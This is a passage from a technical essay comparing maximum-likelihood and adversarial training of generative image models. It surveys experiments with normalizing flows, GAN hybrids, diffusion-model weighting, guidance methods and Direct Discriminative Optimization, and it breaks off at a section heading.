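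Arora and Zhang tested the prediction by training networks to generate faces, using discriminators of increasing width. The estimated number of distinct images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This trend agrees with the theory, although Arora and Zhang described the experiment as crude, and a larger discriminator may also change how training proceeds.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, studied what a limited discriminator measures. For a set F of available discriminator functions, the generator minimises a "neural distance":

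d_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of [average of f over real data − average of f over model samples]

This amounts to matching the averages of many features. Zhang and colleagues proved that even single-neuron discriminators can be enough to make the distance zero only when P = Q. But a small distance doesn't guarantee similar distributions. If every f takes values between 0 and 1, a model that omits 1% of the data and is otherwise perfect has a neural distance of at most 0.01, while its forward KL is infinite. The same bound on the distance holds for an otherwise perfect model that produces 1% junk. The actual distance depends on how well the available functions can detect the fault.

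To control the KL divergence as well, Zhang and colleagues require that log(P/Q) exists and can be built as a weighted sum of discriminator functions. The reason is the identity

KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P) = average of log(P/Q) over real data − average of log(P/Q) over model samples

If the weights in that sum are small, a small neural distance makes both KL divergences small. But when a generator's input z is low-dimensional, its output distribution usually has no density, so the logarithm is undefined and the guarantee doesn't apply. This is consistent with the very poor likelihoods of adversarial networks that produce good images.

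A limited discriminator might also be more sensitive to features that people notice. The handwritten 2 shifted by half a pixel looked almost unchanged but had a very low density under a Gaussian centred on the original. A convolutional discriminator, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, can give both versions nearly the same score. Adversarial training could then direct the generator's capacity towards edges and textures instead of exact pixel values, whichever divergence it minimises in theory.

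Goodfellow's examples from ImageNet are consistent with this idea. Adversarial networks produced animals with the wrong number of body parts, objects that looked too flat, and a cow standing on two legs and on four at once. Such a picture can have convincing fur and still be impossible as a whole. We would expect this pattern from a discriminator that detects local detail better than overall structure, but the generator's design could also cause it. The match between discriminators and human vision is still a hypothesis.

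### Different models as well as different objectives

Adversarial networks and variational autoencoders also differ in the kinds of distribution they can represent. A variational autoencoder usually adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel, while an adversarial generator can turn noise into an image in almost any way. Goodfellow suggests that this difference, or the different approximations used in training, may explain why adversarial samples are sharper, but he regards the question as open.

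Two of the tutorial's examples show how hard it is to separate these causes. In one, a network predicts the next frame of a video of a turning head. When it is trained with squared error, the ears almost vanish and the eyes blur, because the network averages over several possible positions. Adding an adversarial loss restores both. In the other, networks enlarge small photographs, and one trained with squared error gives smoother results than one with an adversarial loss.

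In both cases the adversarial loss lets the network produce one sharp output instead of an average. But squared error corresponds to maximum likelihood with fixed Gaussian noise, so replacing it both removes the noise assumption and changes the divergence. A flexible output distribution trained by maximum likelihood might also restore the ears. Separating the two effects requires a generator with a computable likelihood, so that the same network can be trained either by maximum likelihood or adversarially.

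## What happens when the same network is trained both ways?

A normalizing flow can be trained either by maximum likelihood or adversarially, because it has an exact density and produces an image in a single pass. The exact density also removes the need for the Gaussian noise that Wu and colleagues had to assume. Researchers can therefore train one copy of the flow each way and compare both their samples and their likelihoods.

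Two groups did this in 2017 with a flow called Real NVP. Each of its transformations splits the values into two parts, A and B, leaves A alone, and changes B by amounts that a network computes from A:

new B = B × exp(s(A)) + t(A)

Subtracting t(A) and then dividing by exp(s(A)) undoes the step, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the values in s(A). Later transformations change the part that earlier ones left unchanged.

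Statistical theory does not settle which copy should be better. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) point out in *Flow-GAN* that models of images are generally misspecified, so the choice of objective is largely an empirical question.

### Real NVP on faces

*Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) trained flows with 7, 13 and 19 transformations both by maximum likelihood and as Wasserstein GANs, using more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The faces from the Wasserstein versions looked more coherent. The contrast was clearest for the smallest flow, which learned only locally coherent patches when trained by maximum likelihood. The network's design cannot explain this difference, because the same design could produce better faces with other parameters.

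But the likelihoods of the Wasserstein models got worse during training, until they were worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform model. All 19,867 validation images had low densities, so the result was not due to a few outliers. The training images had densities just as low, so the models had not simply memorised them.

The largest flow trained by maximum likelihood gave validation images an average of 4.27 bits per dimension and its own samples 4.35. These two numbers reveal more than they seem to. The average of −log Q over a model's own samples is its entropy H(Q), which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The average over real images is H(P) + KL(P||Q), which cannot be less than the entropy of the data, H(P). Therefore

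H(P) ≤ 4.27 < 4.35 = H(Q)

Apart from sampling error, this flow is more spread out than the data by at least 0.08 bits per dimension, or about 250 bits per image. Huszár predicted a difference in this direction, and measuring it didn't require anyone to judge images by eye. But the figures don't show what the extra spread consists of. It could be faint pixel noise, misplaced features or both.

The corresponding Wasserstein model is too narrow. Its entropy, estimated from its own samples, is −1.12 bits per dimension. The entropy of the data cannot be negative, because Danihelka and colleagues added the usual uniform noise to every pixel value, which keeps the density from exceeding 1. The model's entropy is therefore too low by at least 1.12 bits per dimension, or about 3,400 bits per image.

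### Collapse onto a thin surface

Real NVP's latent vector z has 3,072 dimensions, as many as the image, so the model's samples need not lie on a surface of zero volume. Adversarial training still pushed them close to such a surface.

Danihelka and colleagues examined the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in z change the image. For the Wasserstein model, the Jacobian had low rank, so in many directions, moving z hardly changed the image. The samples therefore lie close to a surface with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions.

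To see how much this lowers the likelihood of real images, suppose that the generator shrinks one latent direction by a factor of 1,000, and that a real image lies 0.01 away from the surface in that direction. The image's latent value is then 10, where the standard normal log-density is 10²/2 = 50 nats below its peak. The shrinking raises the log-density by only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. With many such directions, a real image has an extremely low likelihood even if it looks much like the generated ones.

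The latent values that the flows assign to real faces fit this account. If a flow matched the data, these values would follow the bell curve from which it draws z, which has a standard deviation of 1. In the first two latent dimensions, their standard deviations were 1.06 and 1.03 for the flow trained by maximum likelihood, but 3.95 and 8.96 for the Wasserstein model.

Training with the Jensen–Shannon objective also gave nearly infinite negative log-likelihoods, so the Wasserstein distance is not the cause. Danihelka and colleagues suggest that a stronger critic might be needed to detect that the pixels are too closely correlated. Annealed importance sampling, as Wu and colleagues used it, would not have revealed the problem, because it assumes Gaussian noise, which thickens the surface.

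A very low likelihood is therefore weak evidence that an adversarial model leaves out whole kinds of faces. The model's samples can lie on a thin surface that passes near every kind of face but misses the small variations around each image.

Danihelka and colleagues also trained the smallest flow on both objectives at once. The faces it generated were more coherent than those from maximum likelihood alone, and its likelihood was not much worse. So some parameter settings give much better samples at nearly the same likelihood, as we would expect if the forward KL penalises implausible samples only weakly.

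### Flow-GAN

Grover and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the gradient-penalty version of the Wasserstein GAN. They used Real NVP for CIFAR-10 and NICE, an older and simpler flow, for MNIST. They also trained a hybrid, whose generator minimises

V − λ × average of log Q(x) over real data

where V is the adversarial objective. With λ = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and a very large λ amounts to maximum likelihood. The table gives the results from Grover and colleagues. The MODE score is a variant of the Inception Score that also compares the mix of labels with that of the training data, and higher is better for both.

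| Training | CIFAR-10: Inception Score | CIFAR-10: bits per dimension | MNIST: MODE score | MNIST: log-likelihood in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 | 7.42 | 3,335 |
| Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 | 9.24 | 1,604 |
| Hybrid | 3.90 | 4.21 | 9.37 | 3,343 |

On CIFAR-10, the hybrid came between the other two on both measures. Its likelihood was 0.67 bits per dimension worse than with maximum likelihood training, or about 2,060 bits per image. Removing implausible samples cannot explain this loss, because it frees probability for real images and so raises their likelihood. The hybrid must have fitted the real images less closely.

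On MNIST the hybrid had the best likelihood and the best MODE score. It could beat maximum likelihood on likelihood because maximum-likelihood training maximises likelihood only on the training images, and the table gives results for test images. Grover and colleagues conclude that the adversarial term acted as a regulariser. The lead of 8 nats in likelihood is small, but the MODE score also rose by nearly two points.

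The adversarial figure of 8.53 bits per dimension is probably too favourable. In the published version of their paper, Grover and colleagues plot this model's likelihood on a scale from 10³ to 10⁶ bits per dimension, and it worsens as training continues. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a different flow and often got infinite values within a few hundred steps. They suspect that the 8.53 and the Inception Score of 5.76 come from different points in training.

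Rounding errors do not fully explain such extreme values. A flow is invertible in theory, but rounding can prevent a computer from recovering an image after passing it through the network and back, and then the density formula no longer applies. Behrmann and colleagues found that adversarially trained flows could fail in this way even on training images, because the generator never receives those images as input. However, smaller and more stable flows that passed a test of invertibility still gave enormous values. The researchers could not explain these values, and they doubt that a hybrid's likelihood means the same thing as that of a model trained by maximum likelihood alone. Their own hybrid had an FID of 420, against 790 for maximum likelihood and 850 for an unstable adversarial run. All three scores are so poor that comparing them shows little about which objective gives better samples.

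### A baseline that copies the training images

Grover and colleagues then compared their adversarial flows with a noisy lookup table like the one described earlier, which places a Gaussian of the same width on every training image. A larger width gives new images a higher density but produces noisier samples.

For a range of widths, the lookup table beat the adversarial flow on both likelihood and sample score, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. A high Inception or MODE score therefore cannot show that adversarial training had learned the data distribution well, since a model that only copies can score higher. Maximum likelihood still produced the worst-scoring samples in the table above. The result also doesn't mean that the adversarial flow was copying, because its likelihood was about equally bad on training and validation images.

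### Separating the output distribution from the objective

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the hybrid produced better samples but had a lower likelihood. Lucas and colleagues attribute much of this conflict between sample quality and likelihood, in models with latent variables, to the usual assumption of independent Gaussian noise in each pixel. If the network cannot predict an image accurately, maximum-likelihood training increases the noise variance to account for the error. The discriminator easily detects the noisy samples and provides little useful guidance. Adversarial training instead reduces the noise towards zero and drops difficult images, which greatly lowers the likelihood.

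Their solution is to put a small invertible network f between the decoder and the image. The Gaussian noise then applies to the features f(x) instead of the pixels, and the inverse of f turns it into more realistic variation. A lower bound on log f(x)'s density, plus the change-of-variables term, gives a bound on the likelihood of the image itself. For the adversarial part, the generator minimises the average of

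log(1 − D(x)) − log D(x)

over its own samples. With an optimal discriminator this equals log Q(x) − log P(x), so its average is the reverse KL. The complete model therefore minimises an upper bound on KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P), apart from a constant, and pays a price for both omissions and implausible samples.

Lucas and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, using the same basic convolutional design each time. The invertible network increased the parameter count by about 1.4%, which they offset by making the generator slightly narrower.

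| Training | Output noise | Bits per dimension | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | None | about 7.0 | 6.8 | 31.4 |
| Likelihood only | Gaussian in pixels | 4.4 | 2.0 | 171.0 |
| Likelihood only | Gaussian in features | 3.5 | 3.0 | 112.0 |
| Both | Gaussian in pixels | 4.4 | 5.1 | 58.6 |
| Both | Gaussian in features | 3.9 | 7.1 | 28.0 |

With the objective unchanged, the better output distribution improved the samples, lowering the FID from 171 to 112. Adding the adversarial loss lowered it more, from 171 to 58.6 with noise in the pixels and from 112 to 28 with noise in the features. These comparisons come close to answering the question Goodfellow left open, since they show that both the output distribution and the objective mattered in this model, and that the objective mattered more.

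The improvement did not worsen bits per dimension, at least to one decimal place, when the noise was in the pixels, but bits per dimension rose by 0.4 when the noise was in the features. The figure of 7.0 for the purely adversarial model is approximate because Lucas and colleagues had to add noise and train an extra network to estimate it.

Making the invertible part more flexible improved the likelihood-only model but did not close the gap. Its FID fell from 112 to 78.7 with three levels of resolution instead of one. Models with more than two levels began to overfit, so adding still more flexibility was not an easy way to close the rest of the gap.

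The FID could have improved because the samples became more varied rather than more plausible, so Lucas and colleagues also used classifiers to test class-conditional versions of the models. A classifier trained on real images recognised 76.9% of the hybrid's samples and 71.8% of the adversarial network's. A classifier trained on generated images and tested on real ones was 73.4% accurate with the hybrid's images and only 29.7% accurate with the adversarial network's. The hybrid's samples were thus about as recognisable and far more varied. The second gap may be so large partly because the baseline was weak, since an older adversarial network reached 65.0%, though the comparison is not exact.

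### Moving between the two objectives

Researchers had combined the two kinds of training before Flow-GAN. The VAE-GAN of 2015 attached a discriminator to a variational autoencoder and measured reconstruction errors in the discriminator's features instead of pixels. Two different images can have the same features, so this model does not define a likelihood for images. Its designers also had to control by hand which gradients reached each part of the network.

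Another approach is to train first by maximum likelihood and then adversarially. Zhao, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Maximum Likelihood and Adversarial Learning via α-Divergence*, found that an abrupt switch erased much of what the first stage had learned within 20 steps. Their method, the α-Bridge, changes the objective gradually, using the divergence

D_α = [1 − Σ Q(x)^α P(x)^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α))

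This divergence approaches the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. In the earlier example with outcomes A and B, one model produces an impossible C in 20% of its samples and the other omits B. At α = 0.1, their divergences are 0.25 and 5.16, so omitting B is penalized much more heavily. At α = 0.9, they are 2.02 and 0.74, so producing C is penalized more.

During the transition, a discriminator supplies the density ratio and a variational bound supplies the likelihood gradient. On CIFAR-10, the α-Bridge reached an FID of 28.1, compared with 33.7 for a standard adversarial network. It also kept most of the 25 clusters in a two-dimensional test and trained more stably than purely adversarial methods. Because the last stage uses only the reverse KL, these gains come from the earlier stages of training as well as the final objective.

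Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows*, let the user choose the balance directly. Their objective comes from the precision–recall curve of Sajjadi and colleagues:

D_λ(P, Q) = min(1, λ) − Σ min(λP(x), Q(x))

The sum is the precision at λ, so minimising the divergence maximises that precision. A large λ favours plausible samples and a small λ favours coverage, so for the two-hump data the narrow curve has the lower divergence at λ = 2 and the broad curve has the lower divergence at λ = ½.

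Verine and colleagues proved that every f-divergence is a weighted combination of these divergences. The weight is 1/λ² for the forward KL and 1/λ for the reverse KL, so the forward KL puts relatively more weight on coverage. This makes precise the claim that the forward KL covers modes and the reverse KL seeks them.

Glow was then fine-tuned on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with different values of λ. As λ rose, the samples looked better but came from fewer classes. Mostly 0s, 1s, 6s, 7s and 9s remained on MNIST, and mostly trousers on Fashion-MNIST. Training for the forward KL gave high recall, while training for the reverse KL gave higher precision.

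This is closer to a test of the divergence than the 2017 experiments were, because every fine-tuning run uses a discriminator. But the published generator update holds the estimated ratio P/Q fixed, as in the experiment by Poole and colleagues, so Shannon and colleagues' objection to that method also applies. The results show that changing the generator's loss shifts the balance between plausibility and variety, but not that each flow minimised its intended divergence.

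BigGAN, a larger adversarial network, lost far more recall than it gained in precision. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.1 to 20 reduced recall from 0.75 to 0.22, while precision rose unsteadily from 0.82 to 0.90.

### The critic and the age of the networks

Training the same generator both ways shows that its design alone doesn't explain poor samples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. In the 2017 experiments, the copies trained by maximum likelihood had no critic, while the adversarial copies learned from a convolutional critic that was more sensitive to some visual features than others. Most of the adversarial copies also used the Wasserstein objective, which is not an f-divergence, so the experiments did not compare the forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the reverse KL.

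Danihelka and colleagues trained a separate critic to estimate how far each generator was from the validation images. Among the flows trained by maximum likelihood, the largest was the closest. With Wasserstein training, the smallest and largest flows, which had 7 and 19 transformations, were about equally close. Both had learned from critics of the same design, which suggests that the training critics were limiting them.

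Some of the likelihood-trained baselines were also weak. Grover and colleagues report an Inception Score of 2.92 for Real NVP on CIFAR-10. Lucas and colleagues obtained 4.5 from publicly released Real NVP parameters and 5.5 from Glow, a later and larger flow. Glow's score is close to the 5.76 of the adversarially trained Real NVP. Better networks and training can therefore remove much of a gap that appears to come from the objective.

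All these experiments used small images, mostly 32 × 32 pixels or less, and flows have improved greatly since. In *Jet*, Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024) rebuilt the Real NVP type of flow with transformer blocks and got better results than earlier flows, though its images still looked worse than those of the best models. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that TarFlow, a transformer-based flow trained by maximum likelihood, produces samples comparable to those of diffusion models. To get there, they also needed to add Gaussian noise to the training images, remove noise from the finished samples, and use guidance.

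Those additions make the original test harder to repeat. Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues explain in *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) that a flow trained on noisy images has an exact likelihood only for noisy images. The denoising step comes after the invertible network, so the density formula doesn't cover the final clean images. Without the noise, maximum-likelihood training of these flows tends to be unstable and perform poorly.

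Ruscio and colleagues avoid the problem by training invertible networks to move images between many different noise levels, which still gives the exact likelihood of the clean images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet64, their flows had better FIDs than maximum-likelihood flows with the same number of parameters. The training objective therefore still affects a modern flow's samples, even without a discriminator.

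## Do today's image models still overgeneralise?

Most current image generators are diffusion models. They are trained by a method close to maximum likelihood, and many of their raw samples look wrong. Few users see those samples, because nearly every system applies guidance, a correction during sampling that moves images towards more typical ones. Whether these models still overgeneralise therefore depends on whether the samples are generated with or without guidance.

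### Diffusion training as weighted maximum likelihood

Training mixes an image x with Gaussian noise ε to get z = αx + σε, and the network learns to predict ε from z. Let λ = log(α²/σ²) be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so that a large λ means a nearly clean image. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that all the common training objectives have the form

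½ ∫ w(λ) × (average of ‖ε̂(z) − ε‖²) dλ

where ε̂(z) is the network's prediction. They differ only in the weight w(λ).

If w(λ) = 1 at every noise level, the loss is the negative variational lower bound on the log-likelihood, up to a constant. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that minimising a loss with these weights minimises an upper bound on the forward KL, KL(P||Q).

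The models that produce the best images use different weights. One popular choice is proportional to 1/cosh(λ/2). With pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise at λ = 10 is fainter than one brightness level, and this weight is 1/74 of its value at λ = 0. Training therefore puts less emphasis on almost invisible detail, which counts fully towards the likelihood.

Training with changed weights can still be a form of maximum likelihood. Kingma and Gao proved that if w(λ) never rises as images get cleaner, the loss is an average of likelihood bounds for noisy versions of the data. The model still minimises a bound on a forward KL, but mostly for images with noise added. The 1/cosh weight fails this condition because it also falls at the noisiest levels. When Kingma and Gao replaced it with a weight that meets the condition, the FID on ImageNet64 improved from 1.85 to 1.68. EDM, another leading diffusion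 model, scored 1.43 both with its own weights and with a version that meets the condition. A model can therefore produce good images when trained with an objective that favours covering all the data.

### Likelihood and image quality

Song and colleagues trained four diffusion models on each of two datasets, once with standard weights and once with the likelihood weights plus a technique to reduce noise in training. In all eight comparisons, the likelihood improved and the FID got worse. For one model on CIFAR-10, bits per dimension fell from 3.16 to 2.95, while the FID rose from 3.98 to 6.03.

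This is weak evidence of overgeneralisation, because the researchers saw no obvious difference in visual quality. Unstable training may also explain some of the change. Without the noise-reduction technique, the likelihood weights raised one model's FID on 32 × 32 ImageNet images from 8.34 to 17.75 and did not improve its likelihood. With the technique, the FID was 11.15.

Later methods weakened the trade-off. *Soft Truncation* (2021) varies the range of noise levels from one training batch to the next. It reports likelihoods as good as those of models tuned for likelihood, with FIDs comparable to those of models tuned for image quality. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) switches between two pretrained models at a chosen noise level. One choice gave better results on both measures than either model alone, which suggests that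 the trade-off comes at least partly from training one network for every noise level.

### Outliers in unguided samples

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence, using data whose distribution is known. It describes a small diffusion model trained on points in a plane that form two classes with fine, branching shapes. Without guidance, the model produced many points far outside the region that holds about 99% of the data. For images, such points would correspond to broken or unrealistic pictures.

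Karras and colleagues attribute these outliers to limited capacity combined with an objective that heavily penalises the model for missing rare examples. The model sees too few of these examples to learn what they look like, so it spreads probability loosely around them. This is Huszár's argument applied to diffusion. Training by score matching is closely related to maximum likelihood, though not identical in general, and the two give the same fit for a multivariate Gaussian model.

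Errors can also build up during sampling. The network is trained only on real images with noise added, but during sampling each step starts from the output of the previous one. If that output is unlike anything in training, the next prediction may be poor. The text models that prompted Huszár's paper had the same weakness.

The network in this experiment was deliberately small, so we can't use the number of outliers to judge large image models. But Karras and colleagues describe a similar fault in an ImageNet model, where one unguided sample of a castle contained rough sketches of two or three castles in unrelated styles. The sample combined parts that belong to different examples, as "New Angeles" does.

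### How guidance pulls samples inward

Guidance uses two models, a strong one, Q₁, and a weak one, Q₀. At each step, both predict the clean image, and the sampler extrapolates from the weak prediction past the strong one:

D_w = D₁ + (w − 1)(D₁ − D₀)

Here D₁ and D₀ are the two predictions and w is the guidance weight. With w = 1 the sampler uses only the strong model. In terms of densities, the extra term pushes each sample in the direction in which Q₁/Q₀ increases, as if the sampler were following

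Q_w ∝ Q₁ × (Q₁/Q₀)^(w − 1)

This helps if the weak model makes the same errors as the strong one, only larger. Take the long, thin cloud of data from earlier, with a variance of 25 along its length and 1 across its width. Suppose both models get the length right, but the strong model has a variance of 1.5 across the width and the weak model has 3. For bell curves, the reciprocals of the variances combine, so with w = 2 the guided density has

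1/v = 2/1.5 − 1/3 = 1 across the width, and 1/v = 2/25 − 1/25 = 1/25 along the length

This is exactly the data distribution. Guidance has narrowed the cloud where the models disagreed and left it alone where they agreed.

A real sampler, however, applies the push separately at every noise level, so it doesn't draw from Q_w. In this example, its final samples have a variance of 1.5²/3 = 0.75 across the width, which is smaller than the data's. Karras and colleagues found the same kind of overshoot in their experiment but saw no harm from it in images.

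In classifier-free guidance, the usual method, only Q₁ is given the label or text prompt. Q₀ has the harder task of modelling every kind of image at once, so it fits the data more loosely. But the two models also have different targets, so guidance pushes samples away from anything that other classes share. In the two-class experiment, a guidance weight of 4 removed the outliers but also left whole branches of the correct class without samples.

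Karras and colleagues therefore introduced autoguidance, in which the weak model has the same label and training data as the main model but is smaller and trained less. Autoguidance removed the outliers without systematically dropping any part of the distribution. The table gives their FIDs for the diffusion model EDM2 on ImageNet.

| Model and image size | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Autoguidance |
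|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512 × 512 | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 × 512 | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S, 512 × 512, no labels | 11.67 | – | 3.86 |
| EDM2-S, 64 × 64 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.01 |

The model without labels had the most to gain. Karras and colleagues judged that practically none of its unguided images were presentable.

They also tested the proposed mechanism by deliberately damaging a good model. Randomly switching off 5% of its units raised the FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and switching off 10% raised it to 15.00. When the more damaged copy guided the less damaged one, the FID returned to 2.55. Guidance also worked when both copies had errors in the noise level of their inputs, but it didn't help when one copy had missing units and the other had the wrong noise level. This supports the idea that guidance works by exaggerating and then subtracting a shared error.

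The ImageNet scores are less direct evidence about implausible samples, because Karras and colleagues chose the guidance weights to minimise the FID and did not measure precision or recall. The Fréchet distance also fell with DINOv2 features, from 68.64 to 36.67 for the labelled EDM2-S at 512 × 512, so the improvement does not depend on Inception's features alone.

### Truncation and temperature

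Earlier corrections also discarded improbable outputs, but without using a weak model to locate the errors. Adversarial networks use truncation, which narrows the noise z. In BigGAN-deep, this left the images recognisable but with very little variety.

Lowering the temperature of a diffusion model raises its density to a power greater than 1, which lengthens the score vectors. For the thin cloud, a power of 1.5 would correct the strong model's variance across the width from 1.5 to 1, but it would also cut the variance along the length from 25 to about 17. In the two-class experiment, lowering the temperature concentrated the points in the densest regions and left the outer branches empty. Karras and colleagues report that images made this way often have oversimplified details and monotonous textures.

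Autoregressive image models usually discard improbable tokens, the units from which they build an image, before each draw. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, measured the effect on VAR with 256 × 256 ImageNet images. Without guidance, discarding improbable tokens lowered the FID from 11.33 to 3.62 for the 310-million-parameter version and from 4.74 to 2.17 for the 2-billion-parameter version. Cutting off this tail of the distribution must reduce variety to some extent, so such large improvements suggest that much of the tail was of poor quality.

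Raising the weight of classifier-free guidance also reduces variety. Images of a class tend towards a few standard compositions, and an unusual palace turns into an idealised one. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) studies this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2 and models trained on ImageNet, using the same initial noise at each guidance weight. For FLUX.2, it presents the five prompts on which the share of images in one predicted mode grew most. These are the most extreme cases, so they do not show how much variety a typical prompt loses.

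### Squared error as a rival explanation

Lin and Yang (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Perceptual Loss*, blame the squared-error loss instead. They point out that exact maximum likelihood would reproduce only the training images, so any new image depends on how a limited network fills the gaps between them. Squared error treats pixels as independent, and they think this leads the network to blend faces pixel by pixel, which can produce a face with four eyes. They argue that guidance helps because it relies on networks that have learned what images mean.

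To test this, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with squared error until it converged, then continued training with a loss that compares images through the internal features of a frozen copy of the model. Without guidance, the FID improved from 29.63 to 24.42. Ordinary guidance gave about the same score, 24.41, and an adjusted form gave 18.67.

The experiment shows that the loss affects unguided samples, but it does not rule out limited capacity as the cause. A very noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, so an ideal diffusion model correctly predicts their average in a single denoising step, then settles on one of them over the following steps. Squared error therefore leads to the right distribution if the network has enough data and capacity. When it doesn't, the loss influences which errors the network makes, so the two explanations are partly compatible. Autoguidance is harder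 to explain by squared error alone, since the weak model uses the same loss as the strong one, and guidance failed when the two models had different kinds of error.

Gu's opinion in *Several questions of visual generation in 2024* (2024) is closer to that of Karras and colleagues. Gu describes guidance as a correction for a likelihood that the model learned poorly, and expects the difficulty to be greatest at medium noise levels. This fits the finding that applying classifier-free guidance during only part of sampling improves EDM2-S's FID at 512 × 512 from 2.23 to 1.68.

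### The effect of scale

If limited capacity causes the outliers, better networks should need less correction. The ImageNet FIDs that Zheng and colleagues list are largely consistent with this. The guided scores here use classifier-free guidance, and the VAR scores were obtained without discarding tokens.

| Model | Image size | Parameters | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-XS | 512 | 125 million | 3.53 | 2.91 |
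| EDM2-S | 512 | 280 million | 2.56 | 2.23 |
| EDM2-L | 512 | 777 million | 2.06 | 1.88 |
| EDM2-XXL | 512 | 1.5 billion | 1.91 | 1.81 |
| VAR-d16 | 256 | 310 million | 11.33 | 3.71 |
| VAR-d30 | 256 | 2 billion | 4.74 | 1.92 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 256 | 675 million | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| LightningDiT | 256 | 675 million | 2.17 | 1.35 |

For EDM2, the benefit of guidance shrinks from 0.62 to 0.10 as the model grows. The last two rows show that the number of parameters isn't the only factor. LightningDiT is the same size as the older DiT-XL/2, but its unguided score is far better, and guidance improves it by only 0.82, compared with 7.35 for the older model.

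Making models larger has not removed the problem, though. Autoguidance still lowers the largest EDM2 model's FID from 1.91 to 1.25, so classifier-free guidance had missed much of the possible improvement. On 64 × 64 images, enlarging EDM2 from 777 million to 1.1 billion parameters left its FID unchanged at 1.33, while autoguidance lowered the FID of the much smaller EDM2-S to 1.01.

TarFlow, one of the strongest flows, shows that a model trained by maximum likelihood can produce good images. But it also needs guidance and other corrections, so it is weak evidence that maximum likelihood alone is enough.

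### Direct Discriminative Optimization

Guidance corrects the samples but leaves the model as it was, and it requires a second prediction at every step. Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) changes the model itself. Zheng and colleagues start from a pretrained model and make two copies, a frozen reference, Q_ref, and a trainable model, Q. Instead of adding a discriminator network, they build one from the ratio of the two likelihoods:

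d(x) = Q(x) / (Q(x) + Q_ref(x))

This is the estimated probability that x is real rather than a sample from the reference model. Noise-contrastive estimation uses the same construction with a fixed noise distribution in place of Q_ref. The loss is the ordinary discriminator loss:

L = −(average of log d(x) over real data) − (average of log(1 − d(x)) over reference samples)

The best possible discriminator is P/(P + Q_ref), which d equals only when Q = P. Training the discriminator therefore trains the generative model, and no gradient has to pass back through the sampling steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is

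∇L = Σ (1 − d(x)) × (Q(x) − P(x)) × ∇log Q(x)

A training step therefore tends to raise Q where Q is below P and lower Q where it is above P. In the earlier example, the data are A or B with equal probability, and the model assigns 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to the impossible C. The differences Q − P are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, so the update moves probability from C to A and B.

At the very first step the two copies are identical, and the gradient is half the maximum-likelihood gradient, as in Goodfellow's result for a classifier that compares data with a copy of the current model. Any advantage must come from later steps or from two settings that Zheng and colleagues added. One, α, multiplies the loss on the reference samples. The other, β, multiplies the logarithm of Q/Q_ref, which can otherwise be so large that the gradient vanishes. When β is small and the models are still similar, the loss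 is approximately a constant plus

(β/2) × [KL(P||Q) − α KL(Q_ref||Q)]

The first term is the forward KL, and the second rewards the model for moving away from its own earlier samples. In this approximation, the method is maximum likelihood plus the second term, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as exploiting the reverse KL.

If β is below 1, that push can overshoot the data distribution. For a suitable α, the optimum is proportional to Q_ref × (P/Q_ref)^(1/β), which has the same form as the guided density, with the data as the strong model and the reference as the weak one. β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, equivalent to guidance weights of 10 to 100. Training to the optimum would greatly exaggerate the correction, so each round is short, usually less than 1% of the original training. The improved model then becomes the reference for the next round.

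A diffusion model's likelihood takes too long to compute at every step, so Zheng and colleagues compare the two copies' denoising errors at a random noise level instead. The FIDs below are all for samples generated without guidance. Zheng and colleagues also remeasured the original models, and the table gives both scores.

| Dataset | Before DDO, published | Before DDO, measured again | After DDO | Rounds |
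|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with labels | 1.79 | 1.85 | 1.30 | 16 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 0.97 | 24 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 2.06 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 28 |

Continuing the original training did not improve the CIFAR-10 model, so extra training time does not explain its gain from DDO. DDO also lowered the larger VAR's FID from 4.74 to 1.79 without guidance or discarded tokens. The original model reached 1.90 with both.

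The improvement is less certain than these scores suggest. In each round for the diffusion models, Zheng and colleagues ran about 20 machines with different settings, measured the FID repeatedly and kept the best model, so they selected for the same number they report. They did not measure precision and recall, and an FID near 1 is lower than the 1.68 reported above for real validation images. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gains, given their size and their presence in two kinds of model. The gains show that likelihood training had left a correctable error, but not how much of that error consisted of implausible images.

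### Adversarial training in current generators

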